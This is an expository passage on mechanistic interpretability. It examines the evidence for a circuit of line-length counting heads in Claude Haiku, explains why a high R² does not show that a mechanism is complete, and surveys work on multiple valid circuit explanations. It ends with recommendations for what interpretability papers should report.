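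Completeness is the hardest to show because it concerns everything the researcher left out. Testing the heads outside the circuit one at a time is not enough, because small effects can add up. Ablating them all together would reveal a combined effect, but it would not reveal a backup head that acts only when a head in the circuit is removed. The formal completeness score therefore also removes parts of the circuit. Averages can hide omissions too. A component that adds 3 characters to the estimate in code and subtracts 3 in prose has an average effect of zero on an even mix of the two.

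For Haiku's 11 heads, the evidence is uneven:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Direct contributions to a count that the model uses | Changing the heads' outputs |
| Sufficiency | Summed outputs that closely track the true count | Breaking lines with only these heads writing the count |
| Necessity | Errors at newlines after ablation of the whole count subspace | Ablating the 11 heads together |
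| Completeness | None | Ablating everything else and checking for backups, on many kinds of text |

### What the Haiku account leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues say that the ten count features completely describe the model's representation of the count, apart from reconstruction error. This is the closest they come to claiming a complete explanation of line breaking, and it doesn't cover the heads that compute the representation.

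One large gap is how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into a single line width. The team suggests it might use the longest line so far, or a moving average that gives more weight to recent lines. After lines of 49, 44 and 47 characters, using the longest line would give a width of 49. An average with half its weight on the latest line and a quarter on each of the others would give about 47, which could make the model break lines too early.

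These two rules would also behave differently if the width changed partway through a document. After a switch from 80 characters to 50, the estimate of a model that used the longest line would stay at 80, while that of a model that used a moving average would approach 50 within a few lines. The team didn't study documents of varying width, so this experiment would help with two open questions.

The model also seems to use a partly different set of heads to measure line width. The counting heads use the previous newline as an attention sink, a token on which a head rests its attention by default, and the team thinks this probably has to work differently when the current token is a newline. The 11 heads therefore don't include every head that measures line length, or every head that line breaking requires.

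Gurnee and colleagues also left out the MLPs, because their effect on the count representation was only a quarter of attention's. But if the two effects are additive, the MLPs would still supply a fifth of the total.

The team also didn't study how the model handles uncertainty in its count. They suggest that the size of a vector's projection onto the count subspace indicates the model's confidence, but they don't test whether later layers use it. A good predictor would need to use this information, because if it estimates that 8 characters remain, give or take 5, it should give a newline some probability even when the next word needs only 6.

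The account is clearest when one next word is much more likely than the others. Suppose the model gives "aluminum" a probability of 0.6 and "tin" 0.4, and only "tin" fits on the line. An ideal predictor would move the 0.6 to the newline and keep "tin" at 0.4. Haiku doesn't seem to do this. The team compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without newlines, and the two distributions were quite different. It's unclear what the model does instead, or how it measures the length of a word made of several tokens when it is predicting only the first. The team also lists special cases such as LaTeX footnotes and Markdown links.

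The simple break rule, which compares the characters remaining with the length of the next token, has an AUC of 0.91. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the rule and partly to Haiku's mistakes about the next token. But the AUC measures how well the rule predicts the newlines in the text, so reproducing one of Haiku's mistakes would lower it. Comparing the rule with Haiku's newline probabilities would better measure how much of Haiku's behavior the rule explains.

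### Why an R² of 0.97 is not 97% of the mechanism

The R² of 0.97 for the 11 heads has a similar limitation. To calculate it, the team added up the heads' outputs and took the count whose probe matched the sum best. If c is the true count, ĉ is this prediction and c̄ is the average count, then

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

This formula measures how well the heads' outputs track the true count. It does not include the model's newline predictions or the contributions of other components, so it does not measure the heads' share of the computation.

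A toy model shows that a component can have a high R² without determining the exact count. Suppose component A writes the midpoint of the current block of ten, so it writes 45.5 for every count from 41 to 50. Component B writes the difference between that midpoint and the true count. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, A alone has an R² of 0.996, because its error is never more than 4.5.

Suppose the line width is 50, the count is between 41 and 50, and the next word needs 1 to 10 characters. With both components, the model gets all 100 combinations of count and word length right. With A alone, it always estimates that 4.5 characters remain, so it breaks the line before any word that needs 5 or more, and gets 25 combinations wrong. Breaking the line every time would get 45 wrong. Component A therefore makes only 44% fewer errors than always breaking the line, despite its nearly perfect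 R².

A component can even have an R² of 1 and explain none of the behaviour, if it writes the exact count in a direction that no later component reads.

We also can't subtract one R² from another to get a head's share of the counting. Several heads track the same quantity, so the gain from adding a head depends on which heads are already in the sum. The five layer-0 heads reach an R² of 0.93 and all 11 heads reach 0.97, but this doesn't mean that the other six do 4% of the counting.

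A real experiment also shows that a high R² does not mean a set of neurons fully explains a model's answers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of zeroing every subset of these neurons with an R² of 0.99, but zeroing all 12 reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by only 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

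But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant, so Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular question. The additive formula predicted the effect of zeroing the neurons almost perfectly, but it didn't explain how the model chooses Paris over Stockholm.

### An illusion made with two characters

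The "@@" experiment is a better test of the Haiku account because the team used their knowledge of the heads to find text that would mislead the model. In the aluminum prompt, this marker from code-change files interfered with some of the heads that measure line length and disrupted the newline prediction.

The model assigned the newline a probability of 0.79 on the original prompt, and the newline remained the top prediction with most of the 180 two-character sequences that the team inserted. A few sequences disrupted this prediction substantially, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||". Half the sequences were a repeated character, and these did not clearly disrupt the prediction more than mixed pairs did. A sequence's effect on the newline prediction was correlated with how much the counting heads attended to the inserted characters.

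The illusion also occurs when the prompt asks directly which of two pieces of text is shorter. If one of them contains "@@", the model's answer depends on the length of the text after the "@@", as if measurement started there. General confusion explains this result less well than it explains the loss of a newline prediction.

The correlation is still weaker evidence than an intervention on the heads. Code-like symbols could distract the heads and separately make the model expect a different kind of document, with different line breaks. To separate these effects, researchers could insert "@@" while holding the heads' attention at its original values. If the newline prediction recovered, the distraction would be the cause. The attention the team shows also starts from a newline, where the model represents line width, so the illusion may work partly by changing the apparent width rather than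 the count.

The experiment supports the account. But the same heads do different things on other text, so testing them on wrapped prose can't establish what they do in code, or that no other heads count there.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

So far we have assumed there is one mechanism to find. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests similarly determine a single explanation of a neural network.

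They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and the average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

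The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone claiming the problem disappears at larger scales would have to show why.

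Intervention tests like theirs are based on causal abstraction. A researcher maps a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm, then checks whether replacing a variable's value with its value from another input has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be perfectly mapped to any algorithm for that task. In the paper's experiments, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on the indirect object task in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A sufficiently flexible map can perform computation that the researcher then attributes to the network.

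Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the method and notes that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. Some variables need several linear dimensions, including Haiku's count, which follows a curve that stays mostly within a six-dimensional linear subspace. Gurnee and colleagues also took those dimensions from average activations and didn't train a map to make their intervention succeed, so the dilemma is much less of a threat to their result.

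Pretrained language models have several circuits for one behaviour, but these aren't always different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 token-copying circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In four of the five models, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices in the analysis, reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing, because comparing their edges isn't enough to tell.

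Yavuz found that different neurons within a single group could produce the same effect. Three small models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the correct answer, Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step, the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons and found that fewer than 12 were enough in all 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preference. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

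A count shared among many heads can produce alternative circuits for a much simpler reason. Suppose 40 heads contribute equally, and the model breaks lines correctly as long as it has at least 90% of the signal. Any 36 of the heads are then sufficient, so there are 91,390 different minimal circuits. But there is only one mechanism, a sum of 40 parts. The alternatives appear because the test measures only whether the model still breaks lines correctly. Measuring the size of the signal would show that 36 heads supply 90% of it and that each omitted head adds another 2.5%.

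### Whether a complete explanation is necessary

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several explanations of a model can fit for two reasons, which need different remedies. If the allowed explanations are too flexible, researchers should restrict them. If the model itself has several pathways that are each sufficient, they need more targeted interventions. According to the paper, a network might implement one particular algorithm, but anyone who claims to have found it needs evidence that rules out the others. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because several can be equally simple.

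Others doubt that a unique explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it can measure progress on practical tasks. Wiblin, summarising a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps.

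*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding models. It argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing.

Much of this disagreement is about what an explanation is for. The curve is enough to predict how Haiku responds to a different count, but disabling counting, or showing that the model has no other way to count, requires knowing about backups and small contributors. Whether 90% is enough also depends on what the other 10% contains. In the toy model above, the rough count missed less than 1% of the variance, but that part determined whether a word would fit.

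Partial explanations are therefore useful if their limits are clear. Causal abstraction, the usual formal standard, helps little with them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that its strict equivalence makes partial explanations hard to reason about.

### What a paper should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state the scope of a claim, its uncertainty, the remaining error and any alternatives they couldn't rule out. It also recommends running the same analysis on altered versions of the model, such as one with random weights. Twenty randomised versions are enough to give a p-value below 0.05. This comparison would be a useful check on an R² for a count, because even an untrained transformer might carry some information about position.

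For a mechanism that many components share, a paper should report at least four things:

1. The range of inputs. For Haiku, this is mainly prose wrapped at 15 to 150 characters. Results for code, tables and documents with changing widths should be separate, since the heads may do other work there.
2. Group ablations. Researchers should ablate the listed components together, then everything outside the list, and give both effects.
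3. The unexplained remainder. They should compare the explanation's predictions with the model's own outputs, including its mistakes, and show where the two differ most.
4. The contributors below the threshold. They should publish the effect of every component they tested, the cutoff they used and the combined effect of everything below it.
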